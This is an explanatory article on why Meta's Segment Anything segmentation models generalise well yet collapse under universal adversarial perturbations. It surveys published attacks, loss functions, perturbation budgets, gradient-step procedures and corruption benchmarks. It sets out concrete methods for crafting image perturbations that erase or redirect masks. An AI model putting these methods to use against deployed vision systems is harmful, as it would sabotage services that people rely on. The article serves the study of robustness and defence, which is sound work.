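# Why Segment Anything models generalise well yet fail under universal adversarial perturbations

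## Promptable segmentation and universal perturbations

The Segment Anything Models (SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3) are neural networks from Meta that outline objects in images. A user indicates an object, for example by clicking on it, and the model returns a mask, a map of the object's pixels. The models do this well even on kinds of image that were absent from their training data, an ability called zero-shot generalisation, yet a single faint noise pattern can disable them. *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) added one such pattern to 2,000 photographs from SA-1B, SAM's own training collection, and prompted SAM with points. The average overlap between SAM's masks and the reference masks fell from 77.21 to 0.14 per cent.

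Such a pattern is called a universal adversarial perturbation. It works broadly in large part because of how SAM splits computation between one large network and two small ones.

### From pixels to a mask

SAM has no fixed list of classes, unlike older segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a listed class such as road or pedestrian. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained it on a task they named promptable segmentation, in which the model receives a point, a box or a rough mask and must return a valid mask for at least one object that the prompt could refer to. If the point is on a shirt, for example, a mask of either the shirt or the person wearing it is valid.

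The large network is the image encoder, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches and uses an operation called attention to repeatedly update the description of each patch with information from the others. SAM first rescales the image and pads it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels then give a grid of 64 by 64 positions, and the encoder outputs 256 numbers for each position. These numbers, about a million in total, are called features, and they are the only information about the image that the rest of the model receives.

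The encoder began as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns from unlabelled images by filling in gaps. The procedure in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) removes a random 75 per cent of each image's patches, and the encoder processes only the rest. A small decoder then predicts the pixel values of the missing patches, and the training error is measured only on those patches. Mintun and colleagues took a large encoder pretrained this way and trained it further on masks. Neither the pixel-filling objective nor the later mask objective contains a term that rewards stable features under small adversarial changes to the input.

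The first small network, the prompt encoder, turns the user's prompt into vectors that are also 256 numbers long. A point becomes the sum of two vectors, one for its location and one for its type (foreground or background). A box becomes two vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. The encoder shrinks a rough mask to the 64 by 64 grid and adds it to the features position by position. Mintun and colleagues also tried free text, but only as a proof of concept.

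The mask decoder, the other small network, combines the two. It has just two layers, and each runs through the same four steps. The prompt vectors exchange information with one another; they then draw information from the image features; a small network updates each of them separately; and finally the image features draw information from the prompt vectors. After the second layer the decoder enlarges the feature grid fourfold and computes one more vector, $w$, from the prompt and image together. The score of each location $(i,j)$ is the product of $w$ with the enlarged feature vector $u_{ij}$ at that place:

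$$s_{ij} = w \cdot u_{ij}, \qquad (i,j) \text{ is in the mask if } s_{ij} > 0.$$

The threshold score of zero corresponds to a foreground probability of one half. An attacker can remove an object from the output just by pushing its pixels' scores from above zero to below, without making the model mistake the object for another kind.

The decoder produces three masks for a single ambiguous click, typically covering a whole object, a part and a subpart, and estimates the accuracy of each. It returns only one mask when given several prompts.

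The mask decoder needs less than 1 per cent of the image encoder's computation. Once the image features exist, the prompt encoder and mask decoder can answer a prompt in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. SAM therefore encodes an image once and reuses the result for every click and box, which makes it pleasant to use but also gives an attacker a single point of failure. Croce and Hein (2023) point out in *Segment (Almost) Nothing* that the encoding depends only on the image, so distorted features spoil the masks for many different prompts at once.

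### The training data

No web-scale collection of masks existed in 2023, so Mintun and colleagues built one with the model's help. Professional annotators first produced 4.3 million masks in 120,000 images, with an early SAM as their clicking tool. They then added 5.9 million masks in another 180,000 images, concentrating on less prominent objects that an automatic detector had not already marked. In the last stage the model worked without annotators. The team prompted it with a grid of 32 by 32 points per image and kept the masks to which it assigned high confidence and which hardly changed when the threshold moved from −1 to +1. (That filter tests stability against a shift of the threshold. It says nothing about a shift in the image.)

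The result is SA-1B, with 11 million licensed photographs and 1.1 billion masks, or about 100 per image. The released dataset contains only automatic masks, and the standard SAM was trained on these alone, for roughly two passes through the data and without augmentation. During training, software simulated a user by prompting for each mask with a random point or box, then adding points where the last prediction was wrong.

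The model was trained on its own output, which sounds circular, but Mintun and colleagues checked the quality of that output. Annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks in 500 images, and in 94 per cent of cases the corrected mask overlapped the original by more than 90 per cent. Masks drawn by two human annotators typically overlap by 85 to 91 per cent. The automatic masks are clearly good, though the comparison probably favours the model somewhat because the annotators started from its masks and not from a blank image.

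*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends this design to video by adding a memory of earlier frames. For a single image, the memory is empty and the model behaves like SAM. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also finds every instance of a concept that the user names in a short phrase or shows by example, and adds a presence score that estimates whether the concept occurs in the image.

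### One pattern for all images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. For an image $x$, it is a grid of numbers $\delta$ of the same size, and the model receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The meaning of "small" is a convention, and attacks on SAM commonly use the ℓ∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value in the grid. The budget, $\varepsilon$, is the upper limit on this norm.

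Zhou and colleagues set the budget at 10/255. Digital images store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 10. The norm limits the size of each change but not how many values change. A SAM input has about three million values and the attacker may alter all of them, so changes too faint to notice individually can add up to a large effect on the features.

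An attacker with one image in mind looks for the $\delta$ that does the most damage to that image. The result is an image-specific perturbation. For a universal perturbation the attacker maximises an average instead:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\,P}\big[\,L\big(f(x+\delta, P),\, f(x, P)\big)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $P$ the prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of images, and $L$ a measure of how much the perturbed image's mask differs from the clean image's mask. Zhou and colleagues define the error more simply, as whether the two masks differ. This yes-or-no error gives no gradient to follow, so practical attacks replace it with a smooth loss.

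The problem is hard because the attacker must choose one $\delta$ for the whole average rather than one per image. An image-specific perturbation can exploit peculiarities of a single image, such as a weak edge or an object that SAM barely detects. A universal perturbation must degrade the segmentation on average, over images the attacker has never seen and, with SAM, for prompts that users have not yet chosen. The attacker cannot average over all possible images, so they use a sample, the surrogate dataset. A typical attack computes the gradient of the loss for these images, averages it, moves every value of $\delta$ a small step in the direction that harms the segmentation, and clips any value that exceeds the budget. It repeats this for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Applying the finished perturbation to a new image then takes one addition. Whether it works there depends on how well $\delta$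 generalises from the surrogate dataset, just as a trained model's performance on new data depends on how well it generalises from its training set.

### The first universal perturbations

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017) showed that such patterns exist for networks that classify whole images. Its algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current pattern already changes. For each remaining image, it finds the smallest addition to the pattern that would change the label, makes that addition, and shrinks the result to stay within the size limit. It repeats these passes until the pattern fools a chosen share of the set.

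They computed patterns from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested them on 50,000 other images. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10 steps. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, ranged across six networks from 77.8 per cent (VGG-19) to 93.7 per cent (VGG-F), and was 84.0 per cent for ResNet-152, the deepest. The rates were almost the same on the images used for the computation, so the patterns were not merely fitted to those images. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of new images.

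A network has more than one such pattern. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the images, they got different patterns for the same network, with little in common pixel by pixel (normalised inner products of at most 0.1). This makes it doubtful that training a network on perturbed images would protect it. When the researchers trained VGG-F for five more passes on images carrying patterns from a pool of ten, a new pattern computed against the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7. The patterns also worked, less reliably, on networks they had not been computed for. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than 53 per cent of images.

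Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, found universal perturbations for segmentation networks, which had looked harder to attack than classifiers. A segmentation network predicts a label for every pixel rather than one for the whole image. Each prediction depends on a wide region of the input that overlaps with the regions for neighbouring pixels, so an attacker cannot tune the noise for one pixel without affecting the predictions around it. They attacked FCN-8s, a network that assigns one of 19 classes to each pixel, on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German and other cities.

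Their first attack aimed to make the network output the same street scene whatever the camera recorded. They averaged gradients over all 2,975 training images and, with a budget of 10 steps, made the network assign 91.0 per cent of the pixels in unseen validation images to the class prescribed by the target scene. The figure was 60.9 per cent at 2 steps and 96.3 per cent at 20. To a human eye, the original scene still clearly dominates the perturbed image. When amplified, the noise shows the outline of the target scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where the buildings should be.

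The second attack more closely resembles what later happened to SAM. It aimed to erase pedestrians from the segmentation and leave everything else unchanged. On unseen images, 92 per cent of the pixels that the network had labelled as pedestrian changed to another class, while 86 per cent of the remaining pixels kept the label the attack intended. This success depended mostly on how the loss weighted the pixels. Pedestrians fill little of a street scene, so a loss that weights all pixels equally mainly preserves the background, and with that loss the attack hid only 41 per cent of pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues had to shift nearly all the weight to the pedestrians. The remaining misses on new images came from overfitting, since the pattern hid practically every pedestrian in the training images, and using more training images helped.

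When they added the fixed-scene pattern to images for a different network, PSPNet, the overlap between its output and the human annotations fell from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent. But the pattern did not make PSPNet output the target scene, since the overlap with that scene was only 9.5 per cent.

FCN-8s and PSPNet assign each pixel a class from a fixed list. These attacks rely on that list because it gives them a wrong class to push each pixel towards. SAM's masks have no class labels, so an attack on SAM needs a different objective.

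### How to score a damaged mask

The fooling rate measures how often labels change, so it does not suit masks, which can be slightly off, half missing or gone. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey of the field, describes it as well defined for classification but unclear for segmentation. The usual measure for masks is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Suppose SAM's mask and an annotator's mask cover 100 pixels each and share 60. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 60/140, or about 43 per cent. The measure is strict, since each mask contains 60 per cent of the other and the score is still under half. Identical masks score 100 per cent, and an empty mask scores 0 against any object. The average over many masks is the mean IoU, or mIoU.

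The formula does not specify what the model's mask should be compared with. Some studies use the dataset's annotations, while others use the model's own output on the clean image. The choice can change a result considerably. If a perturbation wipes out the 43 per cent mask from the example, it lowers the score by 43 points when measured against the annotation, but by 100 points when measured against the clean output, because the clean output scores 100 against itself by definition.

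Human annotations are the better guide to whether the model is still useful, but the starting score then reflects the model's ordinary mistakes and ambiguity in the prompt. On photographs of people, Mintun and colleagues measured an mIoU of about 55 per cent with one point and about 90 per cent with three, probably in large part because one click does not settle which object the user wants. A perturbation can even raise a score against annotations by chance, as Zhou and colleagues observed with a few older attack methods. Comparing with the model's output on the clean image isolates the effect of the perturbation, but treats that clean output as correct. Metzen and colleagues used the network's clean output for their pedestrian figures and human annotations for their PSPNet figures.

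The fall from 77.21 to 0.14 per cent is measured against SA-1B's masks, which were generated by a version of SAM with a deeper decoder, not drawn by humans. The attacked model was a SAM with a smaller encoder, so the 77.21 per cent measures agreement between two related models. This doesn't matter much for the attack. On ADE20K, which has human annotations, the same perturbation reduced the mIoU from 65.39 to 0.24 per cent.

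The term "attack success rate" also has different meanings in the original papers. Zhou and colleagues use it for the fall in mIoU, in percentage points, while Metzen and colleagues use it for the share of pixels that reached the target class, so the two papers' values are not directly comparable.

### What the attacker has access to

Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which white-box attackers have full knowledge of the system and black-box attackers have only limited access. For SAM, the distinction depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker who has them can compute exactly how each pixel value influences the output, which the gradient steps above require. An attacker without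 them can compute a pattern on another model and hope that it transfers to SAM.

White-box access, often an unrealistic assumption, is the normal case for the Segment Anything models because Meta has published the weights of all three. The black-box case arises mostly when a hospital or company adapts SAM to its own images and keeps the adapted weights private.

Zhou and colleagues describe their setting as quasi-black-box: the attacker has the official SAM, but neither its training data nor the images that users will submit. This term understates the attacker's access, since the attack is white-box with respect to the model and only the images and prompts are unknown, as with any universal perturbation. The headline result also does not quite fit the definition, because the pattern that reduced SAM's score to 0.14 per cent was computed from 100 images of SA-1B, SAM's training data. Patterns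 computed from three other datasets left SAM with scores between 2.46 and 22.11 per cent on the same test images. Even the weakest of these, computed from street scenes, reduced SAM's score by more than two thirds.

Both kinds of attacker must also be able to change the digital image before the model receives it. Metzen and colleagues note that their method does not directly provide a physical-world attack, because it requires precise control over pixel values. Tampering with an uploaded file or a video stream gives an attacker that control, unlike hanging a poster in front of the camera.

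## What tests of generalisation measure and what an attacker looks for

The main evidence for SAM's zero-shot ability is a test by Mintun and colleagues on 23 segmentation datasets that were not part of its training. These include kinds of image that, as far as the team knows, do not occur in SA-1B, such as underwater photographs and scenes from a camera wearer's point of view. SAM received one click at the centre of each object's reference mask, and the team scored the output mask with the highest model confidence. They compared the results with those of RITM, the strongest of the earlier click-based networks they tried.

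SAM's mIoU against the datasets' reference masks was higher than RITM's on 16 of the 23 datasets, by as much as 47 points. Ambiguity explains much of its lower scores on the other seven. When SAM was scored on whichever of its three masks best matched the reference, its mIoU was higher than RITM's on all 23. That comparison favours SAM, since RITM offers only one mask, so annotators also rated masks from 1 to 10. SAM's average ratings were between 7 and 9, the range the guidelines define for masks with small and rare errors. Annotators preferred SAM's masks to RITM's even on datasets where SAM's mIoU was lower. With more clicks per object, the gap between the models shrank.

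Mintun and colleagues then tried SAM on tasks it was not trained for. To detect edges, they prompted it with a grid of points and traced the borders of the resulting masks. On BSDS500, a standard edge dataset, this scored 0.768 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The classic Canny edge detector scores 0.600, and HED, a network trained on BSDS500, scores 0.788. On LVIS, a dataset with many object categories, they measured the share of annotated objects SAM found when allowed up to 1,000 masks per image. SAM trailed ViTDet, a detector trained on LVIS, over all objects (59.3 against 63.0 per cent average recall) but beat it on rare categories (65.8 against 58.3). One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned what objects look like in general rather than the particulars of one dataset.

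SAM 3 can be prompted with the name of a concept, so its evaluation also has to test whether it marks the wrong kind of thing, or marks something when nothing matches. Carion and colleagues report that it reached a mask average precision of 48.8 on LVIS without training on it, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Average precision measures both whether a model finds the right objects and how accurately it outlines them. They also built a benchmark, SA-Co, with 207,000 different phrases and about 121,000 images and videos. Many of the phrases are hard negatives, which name something plausible that the image does not contain. On SA-Co, SAM 3 scored at least twice as high as the systems they compared it with. The LVIS result is more independent, since the same group built SA-Co and SAM 3's training data.

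While collecting training data, Carion and colleagues used a language model to look for phrases that would cause SAM 3 to make mistakes. This was a kind of adversarial search, but it changed only the words and not the pixels.

### Blur, weather and other corruptions

These tests mostly use images in good condition. Corruption tests are harsher because they damage each image in a way that could happen in practice. Most are modelled on ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers with 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five severities.

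Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, applied all 75 combinations to 11,186 images from SA-1B and 200 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. They prompted the largest SAM with one random point inside a random reference mask and kept the returned mask that best matched the reference. SAM itself generated the SA-1B reference masks automatically, while the KITTI ones are annotations. The table gives the percentage IoU of the object's mask at the highest severity.

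| Corruption (severity 5) | SA-1B | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 56.9 |
| Fog | 87.9 | 56.0 |
| JPEG compression | 81.0 | 48.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Snow | 73.7 | 51.5 |
| Defocus blur | 69.0 | 41.6 |
| Motion blur | 61.2 | 40.1 |
| Zoom blur | 29.2 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that SAM is remarkably robust to everything except blur, which slightly overstates its robustness. Their headline mIoU averages the object's IoU with that of the background, and the background is usually so large that its IoU stays near 100 per cent whatever happens to the object. For a small object, even an empty mask would score nearly 50 per cent. On SA-1B, zoom blur lowers the combined score only to 62.3 per cent, though the object's own IoU is 29.2 per cent. The object-only values in the table still support the weaker conclusion that SAM keeps most of each mask under the most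 severe fog, compression, noise and snow. Zoom blur is a special case because it smears the whole picture outwards, and Huang and colleagues consider a failure there reasonable.

*Robustness of SAM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) tested SAM on the same 15 corruptions, on images with parts covered up, and on style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the colours and textures of another picture. It measured how much SAM's masks for the altered images overlapped with its own masks for the clean ones. Performance was generally stable, again except under zoom blur.

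SAM is less robust on images unlike its training photographs. *SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (2023) applied 18 corruptions to surgical images and found large losses under most of them, even though it prompted SAM with boxes, which are less ambiguous than clicks. The follow-up, *SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery* (2024), found that SAM 2 lost less than SAM on single images but that its video mode lost the most. Adapting SAM to degraded inputs can prevent some of the damage. *GaRA-SAM* (2025) takes this approach and reports better masks than earlier adaptations on several datasets with artificial corruptions.

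Two studies from 2026 extend the tests to systems that label every pixel of an image by prompting SAM 3 with class names. In *ROSE-SAM3*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied six corruptions, including noise, fog and motion blur, to eight datasets of aerial and satellite images. Averaged over the corruptions, the mIoU of their own system against the reference labels fell from 57.3 to 54.7 per cent, and that of SegEarth-OV3, another SAM 3-based system, from 53.8 to 51.8. Both losses are small, but Song and colleagues used only one strength for each corruption and left out zoom blur. *ActiveSAM* (2026) applied four corruptions at the highest ImageNet-C severity. Both of the SAM 3-based systems it tested still scored far higher than two built on CLIP, an older network that matches images with text. Under Gaussian noise, the average mIoU of the CLIP-based systems fell below 20 per cent.

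So the evidence for broad generalisation is good, and it extends to fairly degraded images. But all of it comes from photographs that were either unaltered or degraded by a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the model's weights, whereas an attacker uses those weights to design the perturbation.

### Average error and worst-case error

The two kinds of test measure different quantities. With the image $x$, prompt $P$ and model $f$ as before, let $y$ be the correct mask and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which images, prompts and correct masks come. Let the error $\ell$ be 1 minus the IoU, so that it runs from 0 for a perfect mask to 1 for a complete miss. A test of generalisation estimates the average error over images that occur:

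$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,P,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x,P),\,y)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness concerns the largest error within a small region around each image:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,P,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta,P),\,y)\Big].$$

This formula allows a new $\delta$ for every image. For a universal perturbation, the maximum moves outside the average:

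$$R_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,P,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta,P),\,y)\big].$$

An attacker can always choose $\delta=0$ and change nothing, and an attacker with a free choice per image can always use the universal pattern. It follows that

$$R_{\text{avg}} \le R_{\text{uni}} \le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

The average error is therefore a lower bound on the other two, but it doesn't limit how large they can be. Suppose a model makes perfect masks except on a certain set of inputs, where it misses completely, and such inputs turn up once in a billion images. They add one billionth to $R_{\text{avg}}$, and no test set of realistic size would reveal them. But if every photograph has one of these inputs within $\varepsilon$, $R_{\text{adv}}$ equals 1, the worst possible value. If adding the same $\delta$ to every photograph produces such an input, $R_{\text{uni}}$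 equals 1 as well.

The region around a single image is large enough to contain many such inputs. With a budget of 10 steps, each of the roughly 3.1 million values in a SAM input can take up to 21 settings, so the region contains up to $21^{3{,}145{,}728}$ different images, a number with more than four million digits. SA-1B has 11 million images. A corruption benchmark adds a handful of test images for each original, most of them well outside the region, since fog or blur changes many pixels by far more than 10 steps. Bounding $R_{\text{adv}}$ requires knowing how quickly the model's output can change between the tested images, which test scores don't measure.

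Huang and colleagues measured both quantities on SA-1B with the same kind of prompt and the same score, so their results show how far apart the two can be. Their strongest attacks included projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of small steps and clipping, which they ran separately on each image. With a budget of 1/255, PGD lowered the object's IoU from 91.1 to 66.0 per cent, a larger drop than Gaussian noise caused at its highest severity. The IoU fell to 41.9 per cent at 2/255 and to 23.5 per cent at 8/255, which was below even the result for zoom blur.

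The true worst-case score may be lower still, because the maximum error over so many inputs is harder to estimate from a sample than the average. An attack only shows that the error can be at least as large as the one it found, so a weak attack can make a model look robust. At 8/255, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, left SAM with 65.1 per cent, while PGD's ten steps left it with 23.5 per cent.

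### Why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack

A simple linear model shows how a faint change can be harmless in nearly every direction and ruinous in one. Suppose that a model computes the mask score of one pixel as a weighted sum of all the input values,

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad n = 3\times 1{,}024\times 1{,}024 = 3{,}145{,}728,$$

where every weight has the same size, $|w_i|=a$, but the signs vary. As in SAM, the pixel belongs to the mask if the score is above zero. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$.

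First let each $\delta_i$ be random, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Such a number has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2/3$, so each term of the sum has variance $a^2\varepsilon^2/3$. The variances of independent terms add up, and the typical size of the total shift is the square root of their sum:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{3}}\;\varepsilon a = 1{,}024\,\varepsilon a.$$

About half of the terms push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel.

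Now let the attacker choose the signs. To lower the score, they set $\delta_i=-\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and $\delta_i=+\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the shift has size

$$n\,\varepsilon a \approx 3.1\text{ million}\;\varepsilon a.$$

This is 3,072 times the typical random shift, although no value in the image changes by more than before.

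With a budget of 10/255, random noise typically moves the score by about 40$a$, and aligned noise moves it by about 123,000$a$. Consider a pixel well inside the mask, with a clean score of 1,000$a$. Random noise would have to shift the score by 25 times the typical amount to remove this pixel, so a tester who tried a million random patterns at 10/255 would almost certainly find no failure. Aligned noise removes the pixel with a budget of only 1/255, which shifts the score by about 12,300$a$.

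SAM is not linear, and the example is an extreme case even among linear models. The ratio of 3,072 requires weights of equal size. If only one weight were nonzero, aligned noise would have only about 1.7 times the effect of typical random noise, and real models lie somewhere between. For SAM, a linear formula is at best an approximation close to one image, and the effective weights change from image to image. This matters particularly for universal perturbations, because in the linear model the shift $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ does not depend on $x$ and one pattern therefore works on every image, but nothing guarantees this for SAM.

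Having many inputs does not by itself make a model vulnerable. If training made the weights small enough, even a perfectly aligned pattern would change the output little. The example shows only that a model can be stable under random noise yet extremely sensitive to chosen noise of the same size. Experiments have to determine whether SAM has such sensitive directions, but it does tolerate random noise. *SAM Meets UAP* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added uniform noise within ±10/255 to 100 images from SA-1B, and SAM's masks for the noisy images had an mIoU of 86.97 per cent with its masks for the clean ones.

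## Attacking the image encoder that every prompt shares

In the linear example, the attacker aligned the noise against one pixel's score. SAM computes new scores for every prompt, so an attacker must first choose which scores to target. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first attack designed for SAM, fixed the prompt in advance. It took one image and one clicked point, and computed a perturbation that removes the mask for that click.

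### One image and one click

The attack has to push the object's scores below SAM's threshold of zero. Zhang and colleagues minimised the following loss, where $s_{ij}$ is the score at location $(i,j)$ and $P$ is the chosen click:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i,j}\Big(\max\big(s_{ij}(x+\delta,P),\,-10\big)+10\Big)^2.$$

A pixel with a score of 8 adds $18^2=324$ to the loss, a pixel at −2 adds 64, and a pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. The cut-off is −10 because background pixels often score about that. Without the cut-off, the squared error would also penalise a pixel at −15, and the attack would use part of its budget to raise a score that was already low enough.

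With the cut-off, a budget of 8/255 and ten gradient steps, the mIoU between SAM's masks before and after the attack was 4.87 per cent. It was 16.39 per cent without the cut-off, and 48.07 per cent with the cut-off but a single large step instead of ten.

When Zhang and colleagues then clicked somewhere else on the attacked images, the mIoU with the clean masks was 42.34 per cent. The perturbation had therefore considerably damaged masks that played no part in its computation, but much of each mask survived. Their explanation is that SAM draws its mask around the click, so a perturbation computed to remove the mask at one place has less effect elsewhere.

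The obvious remedy is to attack many clicks at once. Summing the loss over 100 points reduced the mIoU for a new click to 12.47 per cent, and using 400 points reduced it to 9.71 per cent, a further drop of less than three percentage points. All these prompts were single clicks, but users can also draw a box.

Adding prompts works less well when the attacker wants a particular wrong mask. Zhang and colleagues showed that a similar loss can make SAM return a mask of the attacker's choice, such as a circle, or the outline of a cow on a photograph of a dog. In *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) tried to do this for every click at once. Wherever the user clicks on the attacked image, SAM should return the mask it would return for the same click on a second image, the target. High overlap with the target's mask therefore means the attack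 succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues used up to 100 training points per image and tested on 64 others. With 100 points, the mIoU with the target masks was 57.57 per cent on the training points and 47.03 per cent on the test points. Adding training points raised the mIoU on the test points but lowered it on the training points, which they attribute to a conflict between the prompts during optimisation. Erasing masks probably causes less conflict, since a perturbation that pushes all scores below zero removes the mask for every prompt.

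### Leaving the prompt out

Zheng and colleagues solved the problem by dropping the prompts and the mask decoder from the attack. They minimised the squared difference between the encoder's features for the attacked image and its features for the target image. The mIoU with the target masks rose to 75.71 per cent, well above the mask-based attack's score even on its own training points. Other measures of difference worked almost as well, with a cosine loss giving 74.52 per cent and a Huber loss 75.48 per cent.

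The attack works because the decoder gets all its information about the image from the encoder's features. Zheng and colleagues draw a parallel with MobileSAM, a small version of SAM whose developers trained a light encoder to reproduce the large encoder's features and left the decoder unchanged. MobileSAM still produces good masks. If a different encoder can replace SAM's by producing similar features, an attacker who can imitate another image's features should also obtain that image's masks.

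Croce and Hein had no target image in mind and wanted only to ruin the features. Their attack moves the features as far as possible from where they were:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder, and the expression sums the squared changes over all the roughly one million features. The prompt $P$ no longer appears. (With $\delta=0$ the distance is zero and so is its gradient, so the search has to start from some nonzero perturbation, such as faint random noise.)

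A large distance does not guarantee bad masks, because the loss treats all features alike and the decoder might ignore the ones that changed most. Croce and Hein tested this by prompting the largest SAM with one click on each of 589 annotated objects in 100 ADE20K images, at the pixel farthest from the object's border. The table gives the mIoU between the predicted masks and the human annotations. In the middle column, each image has its own perturbation, computed with 100 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. In the last column, all images share a single perturbation.

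| Budget | Own perturbation for each image | Same perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 59.86 | 59.86 |
| 1/255 | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2/255 | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4/255 | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8/255 | 7.33 | 11.24 |

Without knowing the click, the attack removed almost three quarters of the score by changing each value by one step up or down, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Huang and colleagues' attack, which knew the prompt, lowered the IoU on SA-1B only from 91.1 to 66.0 per cent at the same budget. The results aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues ran PGD for ten iterations and the images differ, but they give no sign that leaving out the prompt makes an attack weak.

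### One perturbation for a hundred images

For the universal version, Croce and Hein add up the same distance over $n$ training images and use one $\delta$ for all of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

They used $n=100$ images. Each step draws ten at random, computes the gradient for each, scales the ten gradients to the same length and sums them. The scaling prevents an image with an unusually steep loss from dominating the step. The random draw is meant to keep the perturbation from fitting one fixed set of images too closely. Since photographs come in different sizes, they computed the perturbation at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and resized it to fit each image.

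Finding one perturbation that works on many images is harder than attacking a single image, and Croce and Hein gave it more resources. On SA-1B they allowed a perturbation of up to 8/255 and 500 steps, or 5,000 image gradients in all. Their image-specific attacks on the same dataset had needed at most 4/255 and 100 steps to break up the segmentation of a whole scene. They tested the universal perturbation in the mode where SAM uses a grid of clicks to segment everything it can find. On most images SAM then returned almost no masks, and on some it returned many small masks that matched no object. This happened both on the images used to compute the perturbation and on new ones. Croce and Hein show the comparison only in example pictures, so the size of any gap between seen and unseen images is unknown. A second perturbation, computed from a different random set of 100 images, had similar effects.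 One limited to 4/255 was visibly weaker.

On ADE20K they did score the universal perturbations, which they computed from 100 images in only 100 steps and always tested on unseen images (the last column of the table). At 1/255 the universal perturbation lowered the mIoU by less than one point, while an image-specific perturbation of the same size lowered it by 43. At 8/255 the universal perturbation left SAM with an mIoU of 11.24 per cent, about the same as the image-specific one at 2/255. So in this test a universal perturbation had to be roughly four times as large to do the same damage. The difference between the two is much smaller when both are at 8/255, because both then remove most of the mIoU.

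### Why a first attempt with masks fell short

Han and colleagues made the mask-based attack in *Attack-SAM* universal simply by switching to a different training image at every step. They kept the budget (10/255), the 100 test images and the comparison with SAM's clean masks from their random-noise test, and used random clicks as prompts. The attack reduced mIoU to 0.0 per cent when it was optimised and tested on a single image, but the perturbation trained on changing images only reduced mIoU on unseen images to 59.50 per cent. This is a poor attack, although it did more damage than random noise, which left mIoU at 86.97 per cent.

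They concluded that the approach itself was at fault. The attack they call "image-centric" takes the output for each clean image as a reference and pushes the attacked image's output away from it. The reference changes with each image, so the goal of the optimisation changes at every step.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Croce and Hein got their result with an attack that is also image-centric. Each training image has its own reference, $\phi(x_i)$, and the images change from step to step. Two other differences probably account for most of the gap.

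The attacker must choose how many images to use per step. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied this choice for image classifiers in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*. Attacks like PGD usually keep only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. Suppose that for one pixel value the gradient is 1.00 on the first image and −0.01 on the second. Two separate sign steps cancel, even though changing the value has a much larger effect on the first image. If the attacker adds the gradients before taking the sign, the sum is 0.99 and the value moves in the useful direction. Liu and colleagues found that larger batches gave steadier gradients and better universal perturbations for classifiers, but very large batches made the perturbations generalise less well again.

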